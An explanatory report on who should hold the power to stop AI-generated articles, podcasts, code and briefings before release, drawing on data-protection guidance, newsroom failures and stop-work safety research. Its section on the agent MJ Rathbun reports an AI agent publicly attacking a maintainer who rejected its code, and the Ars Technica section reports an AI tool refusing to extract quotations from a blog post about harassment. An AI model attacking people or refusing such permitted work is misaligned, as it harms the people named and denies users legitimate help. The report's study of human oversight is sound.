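# The authority to stop AI-generated work before publication: who should hold it and how it is recorded

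## What is the authority to stop an AI-generated work?

The authority to stop an AI-generated work is the recognised power to block its release without first having to persuade anyone else. Someone in the organisation might use it on noticing, before release, that a piece is wrong. Newsrooms, research groups, companies and software teams now release AI-generated articles, papers, reports, code and audio, such as the Washington Post's AI-made podcasts.

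Newspaper editors had this power before AI existed and used it when they decided not to run a story. A human author has read their own work, but an AI-written piece can be published before anyone has read it. The reviewer may be the only person who reads it before publication, so it matters a good deal what the reviewer can do after finding a fault.

### The terms

This report uses an invented institute as its running example. The institute's AI system drafts 40 public briefings a week for a website and an email list. Eight drafts arrive at 8 a.m. each working day, and one reviewer reads them all, with at most an hour for each. The director has set the publishing system to send out whatever is in the queue at 4 p.m.

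An *artifact* is a finished piece of work that someone can publish or use, such as the institute's briefing, an article, a paper, an audio episode or a code change. The *release point* is the step after which people outside the producing team can see or use the artifact. For the institute, it comes at four o'clock, when the page goes live and the email is sent. For a paper, it may be the upload to a public server. For a code change, it may be when the change joins the version that other teams build on, possibly long before any customer runs it. An organisation can easily put the release point in the wrong place. If a report has been on a public web page for a week, the authority to stop it at the press launch comes too late to keep outsiders from reading it.

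*Stop authority* is the power to prevent a work from being released. *Release authority* is the power to allow its release, and it may belong to someone else. At the institute, the director has release authority and uses it in advance through the four o'clock release schedule. Because the two powers are separate, the reviewer can stop a briefing but cannot release a doubtful one.

A stopped artifact is in a *hold* while it awaits correction, release or abandonment. An *override* is a higher authority's decision to release it despite the stop. Stop authority therefore need not be final. The director can overrule the reviewer, but only by a deliberate act, and the briefing stays on hold until then.

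The *default on silence* is whether an artifact is published or held when nobody makes a decision. At the institute it is published, so when the reviewer is ill on a Wednesday, eight unread briefings go out to the public at four. A default also applies after a stop. If a hold lapses after a day unless someone renews it, the briefing is then published as if someone had overridden the stop, even though nobody did.

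A *standing record*, written before any dispute, sets out who may stop what, on what grounds, and who may override a stop. A *decision log* contains dated entries showing what people decided about each artifact and why. An *improvised stop* is an attempt to halt an artifact by someone whose power to do so was not settled beforehand.

### What people mistake for it

A reviewer's advice is the closest thing to a stop, but the two differ in who has to act next. A briefing that the reviewer advises against is still published unless a second person agrees to hold it, whereas one that the reviewer stops is held unless a second person overrides the stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets up an advisory arrangement, though for AI models rather than single works. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject these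 recommendations". (TechSpot (2026) reported in August that OpenAI has since said it plans to revise the framework.) Leaders may well follow the group nearly every time, but its recommendations are still advice because it has no power to hold anything back when they don't.

Labelling is easier to distinguish from the authority to stop a work. A label that marks a briefing as AI-made does not prevent the briefing from being published with a wrong number in it. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), a bill, separates the two, with one section on labels and another on review by a worker who may "approve, deny, or modify" what the system produced.

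The authority to stop a work ends at publication, and correction begins after that. IPSO, a British press regulator, holds publishers to a code that requires them to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Writing on IPSO's behalf in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, Steigenberger applies that code to AI-generated material and states that responsibility for published content "always rests with the publisher". This makes the publisher answerable for a mistake but doesn't identify who in the newsroom could have prevented it. The code also requires care before publication, but that duty falls on the whole newsroom and doesn't give any particular editor the power to halt a story.

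The authority to stop a work also differs from the power to shut down the AI system that produced it. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. With either power, the institute's reviewer could shut down the AI system at noon, but the eight briefings already in the queue would still go out at four. Holding one of those briefings would not stop the system from drafting the next day's eight.

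### When the authority is real

An organisation can grant stop authority in a job description and leave its holder unable to use it. The power is real only if four conditions are met:

1. The holder sees the artifact in time, with long enough left before the release point to read it.
2. The holder understands it, which takes both expertise and the material needed to check it.
3. The holder can technically block it.
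4. The holder need not win an argument first.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three are met. Suppose the institute's AI system is running late on a Thursday and delivers its drafts at 3:40. The reviewer knows the subject, has a working hold button and doesn't need anyone's permission to press it, but has only twenty minutes to review eight briefings, or two and a half minutes each.

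A reviewer's lack of understanding is harder to notice than a lack of time or power. A software team gives an engineer three days to review each AI-written code change, and its tools keep out any change the engineer blocks. One week, the AI system rewrites a component in a programming language the engineer can't read. The automated tests pass, and the engineer lets the change through because they can't object to any of it with confidence. To an outsider, this looks the same as a review in which the engineer understood the code.

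A newsroom's rules might make an editor's objection to any story binding, even though the editor has no access to the publishing system. If the editor objects at 9 p.m. to a story scheduled for 9:30, and the only colleague with a login is on a train, the story may be published despite the objection.

The last condition rules out only a debate that has to finish before the hold can begin. Suppose an audio producer has the time, the knowledge and a button that takes an episode out of the queue, but by custom nobody presses it until the head of audio agrees. The producer can then only start a discussion, and the schedule keeps running in the meantime. This condition is the most open to dispute, because it seems to allow arbitrary stops. An organisation can still require the producer to write down a reason, and can judge afterwards whether it was any good.

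### The data protection test

European data protection law has had to settle a similar question about when human involvement in an automated process counts. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve the results without reviewing them.

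The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, adopted its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* on 3 October 2017 and revised them on 6 February 2018. The guidelines require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and to come from someone who has "the authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. A decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

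Regulators still use this test. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats it in full. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance that the British regulator (ICO) updated on 31 March 2026, likewise treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks meaningful human involvement.

"Competence" and "all the relevant data" together amount to understanding, one of the four conditions. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a Dutch version from July 2025 that requires human assessors to weigh all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs. On timing, the Working Party asked organisations to record the stage at which human involvement takes place but did not specify what that stage should be. A legal commentary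 on AI in recruitment, published by Chambers, specifies that the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

On a natural reading, "authority" in the Working Party's test includes being able to stop a work without having to win an argument, but the test doesn't mention the technical means of stopping it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed those means in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines common but mistaken assumptions about human oversight. It lists separately the assumptions that human operators "possess the authority to decide" and that they have "appropriate mechanisms to override the system's decisions". An operator can therefore have permission to stop a work but no means of doing so, as happened to the editor without a login. A summary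 of the same document by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) includes a further requirement, that operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions. This strengthens the condition about arguments, because a reviewer who may stop anything but is marked down for it at the next appraisal will soon stop very little.

A public briefing on housing policy is not normally a decision with legal effects on a particular person, so the institute can borrow the GDPR test but is not bound by it. The test also requires more than the power to stop an output, since whoever reviews a refused loan must be able to *change* the outcome and grant the loan. The institute's reviewer only needs to be able to hold a briefing back. A checklist that the EDPS issued in May 2026 is closer to the institute's case. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers whether operators have authority to "override, suspend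 or disregard" automated output, and suspending an output is much the same as placing a hold on it. The EDPS (2026) wants heavier and more formal oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere, provided that the organisation defines and documents them in every case.

Organisations accept the test but do not always meet it. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) noted evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". One plausible reason is volume. The Article 29 Working Party acknowledged that routine human involvement can be impractical when the quantity of data is very large, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. The institute's reviewer has an hour for each briefing, so the volume is still manageable, though not by a wide margin.

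### One faulty briefing

An AI system drafts a briefing on housing benefit. The draft gives the number of households that lost the benefit last year as 210,000, but the figure in the ministry table it cites is 21,000. A reviewer checks the table and finds the error within half an hour of opening the briefing.

In the first case, an institute's reviewer can only advise. The reviewer writes to the director about the seventh of eight briefings. The director comes out of a meeting at three and reasonably asks whether the larger figure might count people rather than households. The reviewer needs half an hour to establish that it doesn't, and the director is on a call when the reply arrives. At four the publishing system sends out all eight briefings, including the eighth, which the reviewer had no time to read because of the argument over the seventh. The director sees the reply at twenty past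 four and agrees at once. The institute corrects the web page that evening, but the email has reached every subscriber, and a local newspaper has already quoted the figure of 210,000. The reviewer had seen and understood the briefing in time, but had no way to take it out of the queue and no right to do so before the director was convinced.

If the reviewer has stop authority, they put the briefing on hold at half past two and write one line in the decision log, saying that the household figure is ten times the ministry's. When the director asks the same question at three, the reviewer finishes the eighth briefing before answering. The publishing system leaves held briefings out of the four o'clock batch, so seven briefings go out that afternoon. On Wednesday morning the reviewer corrects the figure and lifts the hold, and the housing briefing goes out with that day's batch, a day late. If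 the director had still believed the larger figure on Tuesday afternoon, they could have overridden the hold before four. The briefing would then have gone out on time, with the director's name beside the override in the log.

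## Why do organisations lack this authority, or leave it unused?

The institute's housing briefing went out with a wrong number because its reviewer could only give advice. Real organisations fail in other ways too. Between May 2025 and February 2026, three newspapers, a technology site and an anonymous programmer all let AI-generated material reach the public with faults that one careful reading would probably have exposed. In some cases the people who saw the faults could not stop the work, and in others the people who could have stopped it never looked at it.

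### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 the Washington Post added a feature to its mobile app, Your Personal Podcast, that makes a separate audio briefing for each listener from the paper's own articles. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, described the process in Chappell's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (2025), an NPR report. One large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) turns an article into a short script, a second model checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud.

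Kattleman doesn't mention anyone reading an episode before its listener hears it. Every listener gets a different episode, so hiring people to read them all would hardly be practical. A person would therefore have had to stop the episodes earlier, when deciding whether to release the feature.

The Post had good information for that decision. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, published details of the company's internal tests, in which staff marked scripts as pass or fail, or, on the newsroom's scale, as publishable or not publishable. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The review also concluded that further small changes to the prompts, the written instructions given to the model, were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product review team still recommended releasing the tool, labelled as a work in progress,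 and resolving the remaining problems with the newsroom afterwards. Kattleman and the chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, announced the feature on Wednesday 10 December.

Within 48 hours, staff had found misattributed and invented quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, quoted an internal message from the head of standards, Karen Pensiero, who called the errors "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately." An editor with stop authority would have pulled the tool before debating it. Neither of Tani's reports mentions anyone in the newsroom who could do that, before or after the launch. The newsroom's verdict of "not publishable" was advice that the product team was free to decline.

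The product side had a reasonable case. A Post spokesperson told Tani that digital products go through design, prototyping and then a beta (a public trial version), and that the company launches them only if they succeed with customers. Some faults appear only when real people use a product. The failure rates also make the scripts look worse than they probably were, because the testers' job was to find as many problems as possible and to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. The figures do not separate scripts with an invented quotation from scripts with a clumsy sentence. The Post also warned listeners, describing the feature on its help page as "not a traditional editorial podcast" and advising people in an app note to check what they heard against the source articles.

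Still, a beta that subscribers can play has already been released. The spokesperson put the launch at the end of the trial, but for anyone misquoted in an episode, the launch came when the first subscriber heard it. Public trials suit faults that users can recognise, such as a button that does nothing, but an invented quotation sounds just like a real one. The advice to check the source articles also suited the Post's intended audience poorly, since Kattleman hoped to attract younger people listening on the go. The plan to keep improving the scripts was hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion about small prompt changes, unless the team had larger changes in mind.

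TheWrap reported the following week, in *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, that the Post had kept the podcasts running. In May 2026, Khosla discussed the Post's experiments with personalised AI podcasts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom*.

### The agent MJ Rathbun

MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, a language model set up to work on its own for long periods. Its anonymous operator ran it on software called OpenClaw, gave it its own accounts and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific programs. In February 2026 the agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, declined the change. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of gatekeeping.

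Shambaugh had the authority to stop the agent's code. He closed its pull request, and the change stayed out of matplotlib without his having to convince anyone. Nobody had comparable authority to stop the agent's blog posts before publication.

The operator came forward some days later, and The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, reproduces the statement. The operator wanted to follow the agent's work by reading its blog instead of receiving messages, and so had told it to blog frequently. The operator therefore supervised the agent mainly through the public website, and would normally see a post no earlier than anyone else. The agent sometimes reported comments on its code, and the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to the operator, nobody reviewed the attack on Shambaugh before it went up. When the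 agent passed on the angry reaction, the operator only told it to be more professional. The agent ran for another six days, and the attack stayed online even after the agent published an apology.

Much of this relies on the statement of an operator nobody can identify. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, written before the operator's statement, was more sceptical and said the information available online could not settle the matter.

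Whether the operator approved the post matters less to the question of stop authority than one might expect, because the operator controlled the machine and the accounts and had no boss or colleague to persuade. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, the operator could have stopped the post but had given up the chance to read it first, to save time. If the operator did approve the post, they had a chance to read it, but nobody else was there to object.

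The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the six-day delay in switching off the agent remains unexplained. Shambaugh guesses that the operator, who called the project a social experiment, was too curious about what would happen next to stop it. A person with the power to stop an agent may not want to use it, and in this case no one else had that power.

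### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Shambaugh's story that attributed sentences to him that he had never written or said. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, had finished the piece in bed with COVID and a fever. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) relays his account that he tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog, but the tool refused because the post discussed harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check the quotations against the blog.

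Edwards could have stopped the article by taking a sick day, as he later said he should have done. He said his co-author, Kyle Orland, played no part in the error. An editor could have searched Shambaugh's blog for each quoted sentence in a few minutes. Whoever handled the story evidently didn't, because the first search would have found no match. Shambaugh noticed the quotations after publication and said so on his blog.

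Ars Technica already had a written policy. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, explained in the site's *Editor's Note* (2026) that it allows AI-generated material only if it is clearly labelled and there for demonstration. "That rule is not optional, and it was not followed here," he wrote. But a ban can only restrain people who know they are about to break it. Edwards thought he was quoting Shambaugh, so he had no reason to think of the AI policy, and Orland said he had followed it to the best of his knowledge. A rule requiring someone to compare every quotation with its source would have applied whether or not anyone suspected AI.

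Edwards asked the site to take the article down once he realised the mistake. 404 Media reported that it disappeared later that Friday, while TheWrap reported that it was removed on the Sunday, when the editor's note replaced it. Ars Technica then fired Edwards and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. The guide may be useful, but readers can't stop an article before publication because they only see it afterwards.

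### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

The Sun-Times case, from May 2025, involved more people than any of the others. Early that year a freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, assembled a summer guide called "Heat Index" for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and ready-made sections to newspapers. He asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check them. Ten of the fifteen books he listed did not exist, although the writers named beside them did. Buscaglia said he had submitted his first draft to King Features, which apparently accepted it without substantive changes (Beres and Warzel, 2025, *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*). The company had a strict policy against AI-generated material. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that it was not clear who there was responsible for editing Buscaglia's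 work.

The Sun-Times circulation department bought the guide under an existing arrangement meant to save money. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's non-profit owner, Chicago Public Media, could have ended that arrangement in September 2024, when she had just started the job and staff asked her whether to keep publishing King's special sections. *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* (Telander) quotes her letter of apology, in which she admits that she approved the sections quickly and without much investigation, reasoning, "Let's not sacrifice any revenue." In another passage of the letter, quoted in *Why did no one at the Chicago Sun-Times read a fake...* (Mariotti, 2025), Bell explains that the circulation staff then sent the guide to subscribers under a Sun-Times banner without showing the pages to any editor.

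The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the same guide on Thursday 15 May, three days before the Sun-Times did. That gave the Sun-Times a last chance to catch the problem, but nobody there heard that anything was wrong. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* traces the first public warning to a book blogger, who posted a photograph of the list on Monday evening. When a colleague emailed Bell about it on Tuesday morning, she thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke.

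### How the authority goes missing

At both the Post and the Sun-Times, the staff who decided to publish worked in a different department from the staff responsible for accuracy. Newspapers keep business and editorial work apart for good reason, since a sales manager should not choose the news. But the separation also keeps editors out of business decisions, and a podcast feature or a bought-in supplement can be treated as a business matter until someone finds a mistake in it. Mediaite's *Washington Post Staffers Slam Error-Laden AI Podcast Launch* reproduces a message in which one Post employee asked what justified calling the podcast a product and not journalism when it put words in people's mouths and reporters would face the consequences. The union for Post staff asked Chappell why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard" than the paper's articles, which carry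 a correction when they contain an error.

The Sun-Times bought its guide through the circulation department, so the guide bypassed the people who would normally have read it. The newsroom's union, quoted in Kennedy's *AI roundup*, said its members had not known about the section. The Inquirer's journalists had no part in it either, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), even though the paper's name was on the cover. An editor at either paper may have had full power to kill a story, but could not use it on pages they never saw. The Sun-Times has since decided that a new standards team, working with newsroom editors, must review all licensed material. At other publications, work can bypass editors in other ways. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of such incidents, includes articles by a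 fake author on the American political site Daily Kos, which appeared in a community section where staff do not review posts before publication.

People also tend to assume that someone else has checked the work. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, Victor Lim, a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, said that the company had never reviewed King's inserts because they came from a newspaper publisher, and that "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". Ragan considers that expectation fair, and Kennedy does not really blame the editors either, arguing that King Features should have edited the guide before selling it. They have a point, since no newspaper can re-report every column and crossword it buys. But each handover can make a piece look better checked than it is. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article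 from an apparently AI-generated writer partly because other Canadian outlets had already run his work. Its editor, quoted by Tobitt, called this a "trust cascade" in which "publication itself becomes a credential".

Financial and time pressures both discouraged people from stopping the work. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reported that the Sun-Times printed the guide after a 20% cut to its editorial staff. Buscaglia wrote at night after a day job and told Beres and Warzel that he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, which leaves little time to look up fifteen books. Edwards was ill and rushing. These pressures could explain what happened even if nobody was careless by nature. Each of them gained something that day by finishing the work, and nobody yet expected the embarrassment that stopping it would have prevented.

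King Features, the Inquirer and Ars Technica all had rules against the kind of AI use involved in their cases, while Chicago Public Media had only a draft. Rules also failed to prevent two more recent cases. In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published made-up quotations, although its rules ban AI from writing articles and require a journalist to process anything an AI tool supplies. In August the Financial Times had to add a note to a published opinion column after finding that a professor had used AI to condense it, against the paper's editorial code. These rules set out what contributors may do, but if no particular person is responsible for them, they can work only as long as everyone complies.

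*Essential or Familiar?* (2026), from George Mason University's research centre CARE, similarly argues that no human was accountable for verifying the Sun-Times list, and that every published claim should have a named person answerable for its accuracy. This is better than only banning AI, but it doesn't give the named person the authority to stop publication. Edwards's name was on the Ars Technica article and he lost his job over it, but the invented quotations were still published. In September 2026 the American news site Cleveland.com even put a reporter's byline on a story published during her honeymoon, and she said she had not written or reviewed any of it. The site later called the byline an error and credited the story to a desk that uses AI tools. Naming someone helps before publication only if that person also reads the piece and can stop it.

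Some editors do both. A writer calling himself Daniel Robson, apparently the same AI-generated persona that Policy Options had published, offered an investigation to the news site Türkiye Today. Its managing editor, Ilker Sezer, asked for a video call, and Robson refused. Sezer then checked the evidence and found that it did not hold up. Tobitt includes this episode only because Robson had fooled other outlets first. Ordinary rejections rarely become news, so published scandals can show how stop authority fails but not how often.

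### Why people who can stop work often don't

People who have the power to stop a work may not use it. Most research on this comes from physically dangerous industries, where many companies have a policy called stop-work authority that allows any worker to halt a job that looks unsafe.

Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* describes a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm in Texas. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, yet more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Michael Allen, RAD's director of training and development, said that workers feared retribution, and that some worried about being shunned by colleagues or knew that another department would have to speed up to make up for the delay. He also mentioned the bystander effect, where everyone who notices a problem assumes that someone else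 will deal with it.

The 60% figure deserves some caution. The magazine does not explain how RAD chose the workers, or say how many were afraid and how many had other reasons. People may also act differently from how they predict they would.

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and asked what helped and what hindered them in stopping an unsafe task. The decision depended on the worker's willingness, but also on procedures, technical conditions and the people around the worker. The researchers concluded that a formal authority to stop is useful only in a supportive environment. Obstacles included fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about how dangerous the task was, doubts about one's own credibility and worries about job security. Support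 from managers and teammates made stopping easier, as did a written policy, because workers could point to it as their reason.

Focus groups rely on what people remember and are willing to tell their colleagues. Workers may well remember one tense confrontation and forget a dozen times they put off a job without any fuss. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, tried to avoid this problem by observing the work directly. Rae also co-wrote the gas industry study, so the two are not fully independent. In a three-month study of a water utility, one of the researchers rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and noted each time a crew considered or decided not to finish a job as assigned.

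The crews often stopped work, with at least one stopped job on more than half of the days observed. Operators working alone handed almost half of their observed jobs, in whole or in part, to another crew. The reasons were mostly practical. A job might need a bigger crew or tools that were not on the truck, run past the end of the shift, or cut off many customers' water around dinner time. The operators saw stopping as one way of getting the job done well, not as a safety decision.

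Written procedures rarely led to a stop. All but one of the crews told the researcher that the checklists they had filled in that day contained at least one item nobody could comply with. Some crews ticked the impossible items, some left them blank and some put a cross. Stopping over such an item would only have passed the job to another crew with the same tools and checklist. The researcher saw just one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator found that a leak was inside a rail corridor and called for a railway observer. Unlike the impossible items, this requirement was one the company could meet, by sending an observer. The operator made the call from memory, without opening the checklist.

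Crews found it easy to stop work because they didn't have to argue for it. They told the dispatchers what the job needed, and the dispatchers believed them. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and hadn't been punished. It was harder to stop when a household had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole, or when no other crew was free. If a job was urgent and no replacement was available, the crew carried on.

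Most workers in the RAD study would not intervene, while crews in the study by Havinga and colleagues stopped jobs every week, but the two studies measured different things. RAD asked about speaking up over something unsafe, which often means confronting a colleague or a supervisor. Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew put off or handed over, a much broader category, and nearly all of those were the crew's own jobs. Their results therefore show that people will stop frequently when stopping is an ordinary step and the work can be put off or handed over, but not that workers readily challenge one another. Havinga and colleagues doubt that assertiveness training or authority-to-stop policies are the best way to encourage stopping, and suggest giving crews other ways to complete a job. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to generalise from a single organisation.

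The authority to stop work can also burden the person who holds it. Havinga and colleagues point out that many stop-work policies require workers to sign a pledge, which turns a permission into a duty and gives managers someone to hold responsible after an accident. Eric Bertolet, a corporate safety manager quoted by Safety+Health, warned that such a policy can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility" from the employer to the employee. A publisher could shift responsibility in the same way by giving one reviewer the right to stop anything, sending them far more than they can read, and blaming them for whatever gets through.

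### From repair crews to reviewers

None of these researchers studied publishing, so applying their findings to it takes some guesswork. The social obstacles probably carry over best. A junior reviewer who doubts a senior colleague's article has much the same worries about credibility and job security as a gas worker who doubts a supervisor's judgement. The trouble with impossible checklist items should carry over too. If the institute required its reviewer to tick "all facts verified" for eight briefings a day, the reviewer would soon tick it without checking every fact.

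Reviewers will probably find it harder to stop work than the water crews did, because the crews were handing back their own jobs. A reviewer almost always stops something that another person wrote, commissioned or promised to deliver. Safety+Health notes that American law protects workers who refuse dangerous work assigned to them but does not give the same protection to those who stop the work of others. That rule concerns physical danger, but it suggests that stopping a colleague's work needs more support from an employer than declining one's own. AI-generated drafts might be a little easier to stop because no author's pride is at stake, although the executives behind the Post's podcasts cared a good deal about the launch.

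A publishing error mostly harms readers and the people written about, so reviewers have less personal reason to stop work than a worker whose own body may be at risk. They also get less warning than a worker facing a flooded street, because a made-up novel credited to a real author looks real until someone searches for it. Even attentive reviewers will therefore miss some errors.

In some ways a stop ought to be easier in publishing. Holding a briefing does not leave anyone without water, and an AI system can produce another draft in minutes. The institute can send the briefing out with the next day's batch, much as the dispatchers sent a better-equipped crew. The Sun-Times had no such option ready for the 64-page section it had already bought. To pull it, the circulation department would have had to go without the section or find something else to print, a position close to that of a crew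 with an open hole and no replacement on the way. But the operator of MJ Rathbun would have lost nothing by holding back a blog post, so what is lost by stopping cannot explain every failure to stop.

What happens when nobody speaks up may matter more than any of this. If a repair crew is afraid to speak up, the repair is only delayed, because the pipe stays as it is until someone decides. But the institute's publishing system sends out the briefing at four o'clock unless the reviewer stops it, so the same fear can lead to a mistake being published.

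## Who should hold it?

An organisation has to choose a holder who already has the knowledge and time to use the power to stop publication. It can give almost anyone a working hold button and the right to press it without winning an argument first, but it is harder to give them an understanding of housing policy or a free hour before four o'clock. It also has to make sure that the holder doesn't suffer too much for using the power.

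### Five criteria

The person who holds this authority should know the subject well enough to find a fault, as the institute's reviewer did by checking the ministry's table. They should also gain nothing from publication, which rules out a director who has promised a funder 40 briefings a week, however honest that director is. Finally, they should be available in the hours between the draft and the deadline.

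Protection from reprisal means that a stop doesn't damage the holder's pay, appraisal or job, even if the stop was a mistake. The last criterion is a share in the consequences, so that the holder has something to lose if a bad briefing goes out or if a good one is delayed for no reason. A reviewer who only hears about published mistakes will soon hold back everything that looks slightly odd.

These criteria conflict. Someone who suffers when a briefing is late has a reason to release it, which makes them less independent. The institute can reduce the conflict by asking the reviewer to explain needless holds at a monthly meeting and by never tying their pay to the number of briefings published. It can't remove the conflict, which is one reason none of the usual candidates is ideal.

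| Candidate | Knows the subject | Independent | Available in time | Protected | Shares the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who prompted the AI | Often | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Responsible editor or manager | Usually | Partly | If not overloaded | Fairly well | Yes |
| Standards or quality unit | In part | Yes | If large enough | If senior enough | Only a little |
| Any member of staff | Varies | Often | Someone usually is | Poorly | Only a little |
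| Committee | Yes, between them | Partly | Rarely | Well | Thinly spread |
| Client or conference organiser | Varies | Mostly | Only at handover | Well | If the fault harms them |

### The people closest to the work

The person who wrote the prompt sees the draft first, knows which sources the AI system had, and can hold the work without challenging a colleague, much as the water crews put off their own jobs. But that person usually wants to finish, and may have used the AI because they didn't know the subject.

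An extreme example comes from a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected in October 2025. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's warning letter to the firm, reports that it had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. When inspectors told the owner that the firm had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing the drugs, as the law requires, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. Someone who relies on an AI system for the rules cannot tell when it leaves one out.

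An editor or manager is a more natural choice. They usually know the subject, have the standing to hold a piece, and already answer for it if it goes wrong. (In American finance, a similar figure, the registered principal, approves material for the public.) But managers normally answer for output and deadlines too, and may have no time to read. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said middle managers were "super packed" with daily work before she asked them to take on AI governance. At the Indian news site Scroll, reviewing AI-assisted text tired staff so much that the site now limits how much they have to review. That seems better than asking editors to read faster, though it gives up some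 of the output that made AI attractive.

### A separate unit with the power to reject

American drug manufacturers must leave approval to a department outside production. The federal regulation *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (21 CFR 211.22, eCFR) requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, partly made materials and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records to make sure any errors have been fully investigated, and it approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. The manufacturer must put the unit's responsibilities in writing and follow them.

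The unit therefore has both stop authority and release authority, and a batch waits until the unit decides. One of the FDA's complaints against Purolea was that its quality unit had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. The rule also requires adequate laboratory facilities for testing, so the unit can check what a product contains without relying on the production department. The equivalent for the institute's reviewer would be access to the sources behind every figure.

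Two further features of the drug rule would have helped the newspapers. The unit must approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract, so a manufacturer can't assume, as the Sun-Times did about King Features, that its supplier has already done the checking. The rule also covers products by name, whichever department ordered them, so such a unit at the Washington Post would have had to approve the podcasts before the product team could launch them.

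The FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), a non-binding guide to the drug manufacturing rules, explains how to keep such a unit independent. It says development, manufacturing and quality staff should remain separate, and notes that quality departments normally have equal standing with other departments. A head of quality who reports to the head of production could be overruled in most disagreements between them.

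Distance from the work also has drawbacks. A standards editor who handles housing one day and cancer research the next will know less about either than the people who commissioned the pieces, and producers may check less carefully if they expect someone else to do it. The FDA's guide addresses the second problem by stating that the quality unit's work does not replace the daily responsibility of manufacturing staff. It also states that "quality should be built into the product" because testing alone can't ensure it.

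A central unit can, however, notice faults that nobody could find in a single piece. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told Sharma that you can't tell from one translated text whether an AI system tends to use male pronouns, but you can from 10,000. This makes a central unit a good choice for stopping a whole class of works. For everyday decisions, Fletcher prefers a looser model, in which thousands of BBC staff make editorial judgements themselves and can go to a central team for support. That is workable where staff recognise a hard case, as Edwards at Ars Technica failed to do.

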